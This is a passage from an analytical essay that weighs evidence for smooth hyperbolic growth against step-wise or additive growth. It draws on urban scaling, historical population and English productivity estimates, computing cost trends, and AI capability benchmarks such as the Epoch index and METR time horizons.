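Later researchers have questioned whether β reflects a law. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011) accepts that output per head tends to be higher in larger American cities, but finds that a power law predicts it no better than many other formulas. City size has almost no effect once the analysis accounts for each city's mix of industries. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) finds that income in England and Wales rises only in proportion to population, and *Rich and Poor Cities in Europe* (2016) finds no uniform pattern across European metropolitan areas.

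Part of the effect may come from a few exceptional people and firms. Using data from Sweden, Russia and the United States, *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities* attributes 36% to 80% of the extra activity in large cities to the extreme upper end of the distribution. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) adds that a link between city size and average wages can appear for purely statistical reasons. Wages are very unequal, so a larger city is more likely to include some extremely high ones.

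The most damaging objection to the growth model is that β describes differences between cities at one date, while the equation uses it to describe one city over time. *Scaling trajectories of cities* finds that when a Swedish city doubles in size, wages rise by much more than the 3.9% expected from comparing cities. All the Swedish urban areas show more-than-proportional growth over time, which supports part of the theory, but this result isn't robust for those with fewer than 75,000 inhabitants. The cross-sectional β is therefore the wrong value for the equation, even where the general idea holds.

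The singularity also depends on the choice of a power law. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) considers a logarithmic advantage of size instead. The solution is then a double exponential, which stays finite at every finite time, so no innovation has to arrive by a particular date to avoid a singularity.

### Telling steps from a smooth curve

In principle, the farming era offers a clear test between hyperbolic growth and a steady exponential mode. Output grew about 190-fold in Hanson's farming mode. Over that range, the growth rate would rise about 18-fold under a hyperbola with B = 0.55 but stay constant under a steady mode.

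Population estimates are too uncertain to show whether growth was steady or accelerating between 4000 BCE and 1500. In Kremer's main figures, population grew by 0.08% a year from 4000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.06% a year from then until 1500. That looks like a steady mode, and it is close to the 0.076% implied by Hanson's farming doubling time. But with the rival estimate of 86.5 million people in 4000 BCE, the earlier growth rate falls to 0.017%, so the rate more than triples between the two periods, which fits acceleration.

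Better statistics wouldn't fully solve this, because a hyperbola with B = 1 is itself a sum of exponentials:

1/(t* − t) = ∫ e^(−k·(t* − t)) dk, for all k from 0 to infinity

Each k is a constant growth rate, and the faster-growing terms dominate as t approaches t*. Hanson's sum keeps only a few of these terms. Even if successive growth rates differ by a factor of 100, a suitable sum stays within about a factor of three of the hyperbola over the range the terms cover. The uncertainty in the disputed population figure for 4000 BCE is larger, at a factor of twelve.

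The modern record is accurate enough to be useful, and since 1960 it has not shown the rising growth rate that a smooth hyperbola requires. This favours Hanson's four-term sum over Roodman's curve, but it counts equally against the constant-elasticity version, and a permanently stable growth rate or the start of saturation would fit the record just as well. A new mode would be easier to recognise. World growth would have to jump well above its previous range and stay near the new level through several doublings, whereas under a hyperbola it would keep rising through each doubling.

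World totals also blur any steps that do exist. If ten regions of equal size each jumped from 0.1% to 3% growth, with 20 years between one region's jump and the next, world growth would rise gradually for most of two centuries, although no region accelerated gradually. Detecting the jumps requires separate records for each region, with enough observations before and after its jump.

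## When growth rates changed, and when they held steady

England has records good enough to show roughly when its growth rate changed, and so does the United States from the late nineteenth century. No comparable records survive for most of the world before 1500. Researchers fit curves to estimates for that period, so arguments about the shape of growth depend on how those estimates were made.

### Where the early figures come from

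Most early output figures, like those in the series that Roodman and Hanson used, are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person. The economist Angus Maddison, whose tables underlie many long-run studies, put incomes in most regions at or near subsistence in the years 1 and 1000.

Much of the population data comes from one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admitted that they sometimes guessed at figures. Kremer relied on the book for most dates between 10,000 BCE and 1900. HYDE, a Dutch database of past population and land use, also drew on it heavily, so agreement between his series and HYDE's isn't independent confirmation.

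The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) that, for most countries, the atlas's figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses, and that studies using them miss whatever historians have learned since 1978. He also objects to the rounding. Suppose a population grows by 20% every 300 years, from 0.80 million to 0.96, 1.15, 1.38 and 1.66 million. Rounded to the nearest half million, those figures become 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which makes steady growth look like a long stagnation with one sudden jump.

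Large errors matter more when growth is slow. If an estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the growth rate calculated over the next thousand years is wrong by 0.07 percentage points a year, which is about as large as the estimated growth rate of the farming era.

Circular reasoning in population estimates is harder to correct than ordinary error. Guinnane points out that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the local economy. Anyone who treats their population figures as a sign of economic growth is therefore partly recovering their opinions about the economy.

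Deriving income from population has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher assumes that income per head is proportional to N^γ, where N is population and γ is a positive constant. Output is then proportional to N^(1+γ) and grows 1 + γ times as fast as population. If the feedback exponent for population is B, the exponent for output must be B/(1 + γ). When B and γ are both 1, the exponent for output is 0.5, regardless of what people actually produced.

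AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that in DeLong's data, growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy and the population. But DeLong's method raises its income estimates whenever population growth speeds up, so an acceleration in his population guesses enters his output series twice, through the number of people and through their incomes.

### Whether growth sped up between farming and industry

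In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, questioned whether the pre-industrial record shows any steady acceleration. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the claim that, until the twentieth century, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output, which is the hyperbolic law with B = 1. He finds that most estimates of pre-modern growth don't clearly support this claim and that the best-grounded ones are at least weakly in tension with it. Overall, he concludes that we know very little about pre-modern growth rates.

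Garfinkel regressed the population growth rate on population size for the years up to 1700 and got a confidence interval for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. If population rises a hundredfold, the growth rate falls by 60% with a B of −0.2 and rises tenfold with a B of 0.5. He puts little weight on the result because the data are so poor.

Some of the better-grounded evidence comes from radiocarbon dating, because archaeologists can use the number of dated remains from each period as a rough guide to how many people lived then. These studies suggest that population growth surged at different times in different regions, as intensive farming began in each. Garfinkel gives about a one-in-three chance that these studies are useless for telling steps from a smooth curve. Paul Christiano, who defended the smooth curve in the same discussion, suspected that researchers date the start of "intensive" farming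 by the growth it is supposed to explain. Garfinkel accepted that this was possible.

He also doubts Kremer's mechanism. Farmers increased output by clearing land, keeping more draught animals and spreading existing crops, none of which requires a new idea. More recent data on a key parameter may also remove the prediction of hyperbolic growth, depending on the estimation method.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing the wrong value. Any B above zero gives faster-than-exponential growth and a singularity, so rejecting B = 1 mostly shows that Kremer's exponent was too high. Roodman also complained that people in this debate say a curve "fits" without describing the errors they expect, since any curve fits if the errors can take any form. His own model assumes independent errors and had failed a test of that assumption. He told Garfinkel that episodic growth was quite plausible.

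Garfinkel's interval excludes 1, which counts against Kremer's version before 1700, but it contains both zero and 0.5, so it doesn't show that growth was exponential. Roodman is right that the singularity requires only a positive B, but a positive B across all of history doesn't imply a smooth curve. Hanson's modes amount to a B of about 0.9, even though growth within each mode is steady in the simplest version. A single curve requires B to be positive within the farming era and also within the industrial era.

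Christiano proposed comparing dates that are far apart, which makes the test less sensitive to noise. In Kremer's main figures, population grew 2.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At that rate, it would have grown about 450-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but it grew only 42-fold, so growth sped up at some point. In the same figures, the whole speed-up came before 4000 BCE, as one would expect if farming had caused a single step. Under the rival estimate of 86.5 million people in 4000 BCE, it came afterwards.

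For the Industrial Revolution, Garfinkel relies more on how different the economy was before and after. Before it, farming made up most of the economy, energy came mainly from plants and animals, and organised research hardly existed. He adds that population size doesn't explain why modern countries grow at very different rates, and that some have grown much faster after an obstacle such as bad institutions was removed. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely unless something changes them all at once. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries and that some may have caused others. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal powered them.

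Coal mattered little to world growth before the nineteenth century. Garfinkel attributes much of the surge in growth between 1500 and 1800 to wider trade and to American crops such as maize and potatoes. These changes could happen only once, so anyone who fits a curve through those centuries may mistake a lucky event for a general law.

Even if growth rates rose in steps, another acceleration would still be possible, and Hanson forecasts one. But Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern. It considers the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to smooth acceleration.

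### England in 1600 and 1810

English records of wages and population go back to the thirteenth century. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues used such sources in 2015 to estimate British output per person from 1270 onwards, and their estimates rise slowly but steadily from the start. Taken alone, they suggest that growth began long before industrialization. But output per person can rise because of better technology, more land per worker or longer hours, and only better technology is evidence of accumulating ideas.

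Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate these causes by estimating total factor productivity. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes this as a technology multiplier, which economists calculate as the output growth left over after subtracting the effects of extra labour and capital. Output itself is poorly recorded for medieval England, so Bouscasse and colleagues start from wages instead:

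w = c + a − h·l

Here w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the amount of labour, and c is a constant. The number h measures how far wages fall when more people work the same land. Once h is known, wages and population are enough to calculate productivity.

Bouscasse and colleagues use the Black Death to estimate h, which measures how strongly wages respond to the number of workers. The plague killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages, so the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s shows the effect of having fewer workers. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. They estimate h at 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62% without any new technology.

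Before 1600, changes in population explain most of the changes in wages. Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which indicates that productivity was growing.

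Bouscasse and colleagues date the change with a model in which the average growth rate can shift once between 1550 and 1800 and again in 1810. The first shift most likely came in 1600, but in the simplest version of the model the probability that it came before 1640 is only 60%, and before 1680, 73%. The table gives productivity growth per decade in three versions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

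| Version | Before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% (−1 to 2) | 4% (2 to 9) | 19% (17 to 22) |
| With capital | 0% (−1 to 1) | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0% (−1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the third version. Before 1760, 1% more land raised output by about 0.54%, but by 1860 the figure was 0.29%, because coal had replaced wood and animal feed as a source of energy. Population growth therefore depressed wages less than before, so less new technology is needed to explain why wages rose. The first two versions count the reduced dependence on land as productivity growth, while the third treats it as a change in the structure of the economy. That choice alone reduces the industrial step from 16% a decade to 5%.

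So the Industrial Revolution was a large step in output but perhaps a modest one in productivity. In the preferred version, the intervals for productivity growth before and after 1810 overlap. The estimates have also changed between drafts. In 2023, Bouscasse and colleagues put productivity growth at 3% and then 6% a decade, with the second period starting in 1770.

The finding of zero productivity growth before 1600 is compatible with very slow growth. World population grew by 0.6% a decade from 1200 to 1500, and Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that this implies productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, well inside their interval. A rise from 0.4% to 2% would still be fivefold. World population rose by less than half between 1500 and 1700, so even a hyperbola with B = 1 implies that the growth rate rose by less than half. The larger jump is evidence for a step, although trade may have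 given England access to many more people's ideas than before.

However, the method is designed to find breaks, so it would represent a gradual rise as one too. In the simplest version, growth averaged 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. That looks like a mild slope followed by a jump. The estimates also show no surge after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with starting modern growth.

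Even for England, estimates of past productivity differ widely. In a series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose by 96% between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the difference to an error in the 2010 version of Clark's series, which created a drop of over 20% in a single decade. They also could not use his population figures before 1540, because he had calculated them by assuming a path for productivity, so they used the underlying trend from village and manor records instead. Using Broadberry's population figures in place of that trend hardly changes their results.

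Bouscasse and colleagues find that the population took more than a century to recover half of what it lost to a plague. In such an economy, population can lag behind technology for centuries, so the world population data are only a rough record of when technology improved.

### Steady growth in the leading economy

Economic records are far better after 1870, and they show little acceleration in the leading economy. In Maddison's figures, US income per person grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1913, 1.6% from 1913 to 1950, 2.5% from 1950 to 1973, and 1.8% from 1973 to 2008. Davidson's review for Open Philanthropy puts growth at the economic frontier at about 2% a year since 1900 and finds no sign that it is speeding up; if anything, recent data suggest a slowdown.

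Growth in world output has a more pronounced peak. In Roodman's series, output grew by 5.0% a year in the 1960s and 3.6% in the 2010s. Population growth slowed from about 2.1% to 1.2% over the same period, which accounts for well over half of the fall. World income per person grew by roughly 2.9% a year in the 1960s and 2.4% in the 2010s, faster than in the United States, because poorer countries could adopt technologies that already existed. Catching up can raise world growth for decades without the technological frontier advancing any faster, but only until most countries have caught up.

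American growth has been steady on average, but productivity growth rose and then fell. It was about 1.5% a year until the 1930s and more than 2% around the middle of the century, and it has drifted down since about 1970. Solow noticed the first change in 1957, when he wrote that there seemed to be a break at about 1930. The economic historian Alexander Field has since argued that the period from 1929 to 1941, which includes the Great Depression, was more technologically progressive than any comparable period in American history. Economists usually treat the later slowdown as a separate puzzle.

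### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity grows by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, so its percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises. If US productivity was 1 in 1947 and has gained 0.025 a year, its growth rate was 2.5% at the start, 1.25% in 1987, when productivity reached 2, and 1% by 2007.

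In the equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), constant gains mean B = −1. The growth rate then halves whenever productivity doubles, which is the opposite of hyperbolic growth.

Incomes can still rise by growing amounts, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. If capital receives a third of income, output per hour is proportional to productivity to the power 1.5, so doubling productivity multiplies output per hour by about 2.8. Output per hour always grows at one and a half times the rate of productivity, so its growth rate also falls towards zero.

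Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, tested this additive rule against an exponential one on American data from 1890 to 2022, letting the trend in each drift over time. For each year, they forecast productivity ten years ahead and scored each rule by the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome. They initially gave the exponential rule a 90% probability. The data up to 1960 were inconclusive, but after the 1970s the evidence favored the additive rule, and by 2022 its probability was close to 1. Its average squared error was 0.068, compared with 0.158 for the exponential rule.

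Their explanation of the long wait also helps in judging older evidence. Exponential growth at rate g and additive growth with the same initial gain start out almost identical. For small errors of size σ, the two forecasts differ by n times σ after about √(2·n·σ)/g years. With growth of 2% a year, errors of 1% and n = 2, that is ten years. The break around 1930 extended the wait, because a jump in the yearly gain looks like the upward bend of an exponential. Solow's data ended in 1949, so he could not have told the two kinds of growth apart.

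The pattern also appears outside the United States. In data for 23 countries since 1950, the additive rule had the smaller ten-year forecast error in 22. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, but their table shows Greece. In the median country, the additive rule's error was a little over half the other rule's. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan rose in nearly straight lines, even during their "miracle" years. China is ambiguous because its productivity went from stagnation to rapid growth around 1980. Professional forecasters' ten-year predictions also follow the additive rule more closely.

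The near-certainty needs qualifying, since the test compares only two rules. Jones and colleagues say they can't reject a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. In the abstract of a later 2026 version, they make the narrower claim that American productivity growth is "conditionally additive".

Whether growth is additive also depends on how economists write the production equation. Some treat technology as a multiplier on labour alone instead of on labour and capital together. If capital's share of income is a third, that multiplier equals ordinary productivity to the power 1.5, so it has grown by increasing amounts. The percentage growth rate, which is what matters for acceleration, declines under either convention. The finding does not explain why an ever larger research workforce produces the same yearly gain in ordinary productivity.

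The case is much weaker for earlier centuries. According to NYU Stern, his business school, Philippon used British data from 1600 to 1914. Growth of 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 would have raised productivity by 49% in total, while constant gains of the same initial size would have raised it by 40%. Estimates of English productivity are too uncertain to distinguish between the two.

Philippon's account also requires breaks at which the yearly gain increases. His first version places them in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, and the 2023 version places them at about 1650, 1830 and 1930. The growth rate therefore jumps at each break and then declines. In Hanson's account, the growth rate also jumps at the start of each mode, but then it holds steady. Philippon's pattern also offers a less reassuring explanation for the steady American average since 1870, which may result from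 one jump and a long decline that happen to cancel out.

The gaps between the three dates are 180 and 100 years, so the second is 1.8 times shorter than the first. If that ratio continues, the accumulation formula puts the next two breaks in about 1986 and 2016, and the limit in about 2055. The yearly gain in American productivity did not rise lastingly at either break, though it picked up briefly around 2000. If growth remains additive, with productivity rising by the same amount each year, percentage growth will keep slowing. But neither the additive rule nor the accumulation formula predicted the jump of the 1930s, and neither could predict another.

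The table gives yearly growth rates for the main periods. The population figures are Kremer's, and the world output figures are Roodman's. The lower rate in the second row comes from the rival population estimate for 4000 BCE.

| Period | Growth, % a year | Quality of evidence | Step, slope or stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, 10,000–4000 BCE | about 0.01 | mostly guesses | unclear |
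| World population, 4000 BCE–1500 | 0.03 to 0.07 | mostly guesses | probably a step with farming, then unclear |
| English productivity, 1250–1600 | about 0 | good for wages, fair for population | stability |
| English productivity, 1600–1800 | 0.2 | fairly good | step, most likely around 1600 |
| English productivity, 1810–1860 | 0.5, or up to 1.9 in the simplest version | fairly good, but depends on the model | step of disputed size |
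| World output, 1820–1970 | 0.8 rising to 5.0 | fair, improving with time | uneven upward slope |
| US income per person, 1870–2008 | 1.6 to 2.5 | good | stability |
| US productivity, 1890–2022 | 1.5, then over 2, then about 1 | good, but a residual | step around 1930, then a downward slope |
| World output, 1970–2019 | 3.1 to 3.9 | good | stability below the 1960s peak |

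## Performance trends in computing and AI

National output reflects thousands of technologies, so one technology could accelerate for decades before the effect was visible in the total. Computing is the best place to look for such acceleration because records of the speed and cost of calculation, by people and machines, go back to the nineteenth century.

### The falling cost of calculation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculators to the computers of 2006. Its unit of computing power is roughly the capacity of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. The inflation-adjusted cost of that much power fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

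Nearly all of the fall came after the Second World War began. Before then, the productivity of calculation rose by around 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. Nordhaus found that a change of trend in 1944 best explained the data, though neighbouring years fit almost as well.

The break in 1944 could be an artifact of measurement, because at about that time he switches from timing additions to counting instructions per second. But his index grew at nearly the same rate as addition speed alone between 1900 and 1978, so the switch probably didn't create the break. A more likely cause is that electronic valves replaced gears and relays.

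A search like this usually fits two straight lines to the logarithm of performance:

log y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The growth rate is b before the break at τ and b + c after it. The two lines meet at τ, so the level doesn't jump when the growth rate does. For each possible τ, a computer finds the a, b and c that minimize the sum of squared errors, then keeps the τ with the smallest sum. Adding the constants c and τ can reduce the errors even if there is no real break, so the researcher still has to check that the reduction is larger than chance would explain.

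As with English productivity, such a fit produces a break even when growth accelerates continuously, because a bent line matches a curved series better than a straight line does. If the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, the best-fitting break falls exactly halfway through the data. Ten more years of data would therefore move it five years later, while a real break would stay at the same date.

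Nordhaus also estimated a separate rate for each decade after 1945. The cost of computing halved every 1.5 years in the first decade, but the halving time lengthened to 3.2 years by 1975–85 and then dropped to 0.9 years in 1985–95. He could not explain the slowdown. This looks more like two periods of rapid improvement with a slower one between them than like one accelerating curve.

### A test for super-exponential trends

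Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, made a more formal test. They used six series on storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, including versions that measure performance per dollar. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century, and all of them include only devices that set a new record. The fitted curve was

y = (1 + λ·(a + b·t))^(1/λ)

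which solves dy/dt = b·y^(1−λ). This is the hyperbolic law with B = −λ, and it becomes exponential as λ approaches zero. In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, even after they allowed for errors that persist from one year to the next. A single exponential therefore fails.

That result doesn't establish that the growth was hyperbolic. Two exponentials joined at a break did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series on a score that penalises extra constants. Kurzweil's double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to rank the curves, which lie close together over the recorded period and diverge widely afterwards. Nagy and colleagues considered the singularity dates from the hyperbolas too uncertain to be meaningful.

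In one proposed mechanism, an innovation needs many separate parts and arrives when the last part is ready. This produces a hyperbola if the arrival times have a latest possible date, which is the singularity. The derivation therefore assumes a limit in time without explaining why there would be one.

### What happened after 2005

Until about 2004, engineers could fit more transistors on a chip without making it use more power, a regularity called Dennard scaling. When that ended, heat stopped chips from running at ever higher clock speeds. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 for central processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and now train most AI systems. They print their rates as percentages, but the numbers are base-10 logarithms, so a printed 19.5% means the cost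 fell by 36% a year.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and AI, finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with each chip weighted by how much buyers spent on it. The table shows all these rates as halving times for cost.

| Series | Period | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, all devices | before 1945 | about 23 |
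| | 1945–55 | 1.5 |
| | 1955–65 | 1.6 |
| | 1965–75 | 1.9 |
| | 1975–85 | 3.2 |
| | 1985–95 | 0.9 |
| | 1995–2006 | 1.1 |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2000–05 | 1.5 |
| | 2005–15 | 3.4 |
| | 2015–22 | 21 |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2006–15 | 2.1 |
| | 2015–22 | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 2023–25 | 1.7 |

The three sources measure different things, so only changes within a series are reliable. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but in their figures the decline in CPU costs had already slowed by half after 2005. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) also reported a slowdown, from a tenfold gain per dollar about every four years to one every 10 to 16 years. The CPU figure of 21 years is an average of four benchmarks. The cost halved in 6 to 13 years on three of them and rose on the fourth, perhaps partly because AI had increased demand for such chips and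 the pandemic had disrupted supply.

Curves that assume accelerating progress have predicted computing performance poorly. Kurzweil's formula, which he fitted to twentieth-century machines, implies that computing power per dollar should have been doubling every eleven months by 2022. GPUs took about four times as long. A hyperbola for the cost of calculation also fails, because it requires doubling times that never lengthen. The recent rate for AI chips is faster, but still slower than in the 1990s.

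Extrapolation is risky even for steady trends. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts based on the date did about as well as forecasts based on cumulative production. The two are hard to separate because production itself usually grows exponentially. If production is the cause, a boom in chip-making could speed up the fall in costs and a slump could slow it, even if the relationship between production and cost stayed the same. The paper also found that forecasting error, measured in logarithms, grows roughly with the square of the forecasting horizon, so looking twice as far ahead makes the error roughly four times as large.

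### A break in the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, is the closest thing to a general performance series for AI systems. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, estimates that growth in the best available score accelerated in April 2024. The score then rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

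A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. This favours a break over continuous acceleration, because a rate climbing smoothly from 8 to 15 points a year should have risen further in another nine months, and it didn't.

Individual models show a less clear pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 9, 12 and then 16 points a year between these releases, which could suggest steady acceleration. A trend fitted to the whole frontier is a better guide than four hand-picked releases, but two years of data can't rule out a further slow rise in the rate of improvement.

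### How long a task AI can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. Its original study, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, describe it, gave 28 models 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model METR fitted

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

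where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon".

METR plotted the logarithm of h against release date for the 15 frontier models. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98), with h doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic fits to h, but the exponential fitted substantially better than either.

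METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimated doubling time to about 196 days over the full series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Hyperbolic growth would produce shorter doubling times in later windows, but so would a single speed-up around 2023 or 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling. Subtracting it from the roughly eight doublings that the 89-day rate implies for 2024 and 2025 lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

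Later readings are slower than that:

- The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.
- Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives 4 to 4.5 months.
- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

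These doubling times are close to METR's own figure of 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. The simplest explanation is that horizons have followed one fairly steady trend since GPT-4, faster than the earlier one, with an especially quick stretch in 2024 and 2025. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes. Three years later, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is at least eight doublings, or one about every four and a half months.

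Newer models are hard to add to the series because the longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 16 hours, and METR considers horizon estimates above that unreliable. It described its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, and it doesn't seem to have published a usable horizon for any later model. The series therefore can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed since the spring of 2026.

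### Horizons that become infinite

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, gives weight to a super-exponential path for the time horizon, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The argument is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require a model to learn something new.

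If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take a total of 4/0.1 = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. This is the accumulation formula with α = 1.11. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the total is 80 months. The date depends only on the length of the next doubling and the percentage by which later ones shrink, so a model that could manage only one-second tasks would have the same date if its doubling times were the same.

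The data provide little evidence about that percentage. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take about 14 months if the doubling time stayed at four months and 12 months if it shrank by 10% with each doubling, a difference well within the noise. Extending the shrinking series backwards is a stricter test, and it implies that the last eight doublings took about 53 months, when they took about 36. A smaller percentage or no shrinkage would fit better. METR also found that an exponential fit better than a hyperbola, which counts against the super-exponential path, although that comparison used only early models.

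### S-curves fitted to the same horizons

Ge and colleagues argue that the same data are compatible with a plateau. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of METR's 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025, and found that growth passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Their curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes, whereas METR had minimised errors in the logarithm. In minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon adds 324 to the sum of squared errors, while a 100% error on a five-minute horizon adds only 25. A curve can therefore score better by fitting the last few models closely, even if it fits the rest poorly. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

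They also give a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. As in Kurzweil's account of computing, a new S-curve can keep capability growing when an old one levels off, but growth stops without a further breakthrough.

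The paper proves a theorem for a simplified case in which k equal S-curves multiply together, but its implications are less favourable than the paper suggests. At first every component grows, so the total grows k times as fast as one of them. The growth rate then drops each time a component levels off, so with three components it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. The growth rate in METR's data rose after 2023 instead. The version of the model fitted to data can accelerate, because reasoning has no effect at first and then multiplies the total, but that acceleration comes from a new technology and not from the general theorem.

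Later models allow a partial test of the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January table, so the curve should level off below about seven hours. This conversion is approximate because Ge and colleagues appear to have used METR's earlier estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16, so the single S-curve's prediction was wrong.

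The two-part model is harder to reject. Its projection stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026. Starting from GPT-5, that exponential reaches only about 10 or 11 hours by then, so both curves were already too low months before they were due to diverge. But in the model, the reasoning component is only halfway up its S-curve in June 2026, and the total could still nearly double. A plateau somewhat above 16 hours remains possible, and METR's tasks can't detect one.

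The Epoch index had not levelled off by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points above GPT-5. A defender of the hypothesis could attribute that to a further breakthrough, but anyone can explain continued growth by adding another S-curve, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. To make it testable, its supporters would have to say beforehand what counts as a new component.

### Why the choice of measure matters

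The shape of a trend can depend on the units. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo scale. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. On that measure, the programs have improved exponentially.

The Epoch index rises 14 points a year, which is linear on the index but exponential on any scale whose logarithm is the index. Because the index's zero point is arbitrary, its percentage growth rate is meaningless, and nobody can use the index to estimate a feedback exponent B. METR's horizon has real units, but its logarithm also rises linearly. Calling the index linear and the horizon exponential therefore doesn't establish which shows faster progress.

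Even benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can give different results. Nordhaus compared two tests of office software on the same 30 personal computers over eleven months. One showed performance per dollar improving by 38% a year and the other by 24%, and their results differed even for the same version of Excel. Over longer periods, the tasks also change. Many tasks in a modern benchmark were impossible a century ago, so an index based on them would show an even larger fall in cost.

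*Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports that small arms have improved super-exponentially over about 800 years. Its measure combines several features of each weapon, and the study derived the combination and the growth curve together from the historical data. Projectile kinetic energy, a simpler measure, followed neither an exponential nor a super-exponential trend. Choosing the combined measure partly for its regularity weakens that regularity as evidence, although the measure may well describe a weapon better than kinetic energy does.

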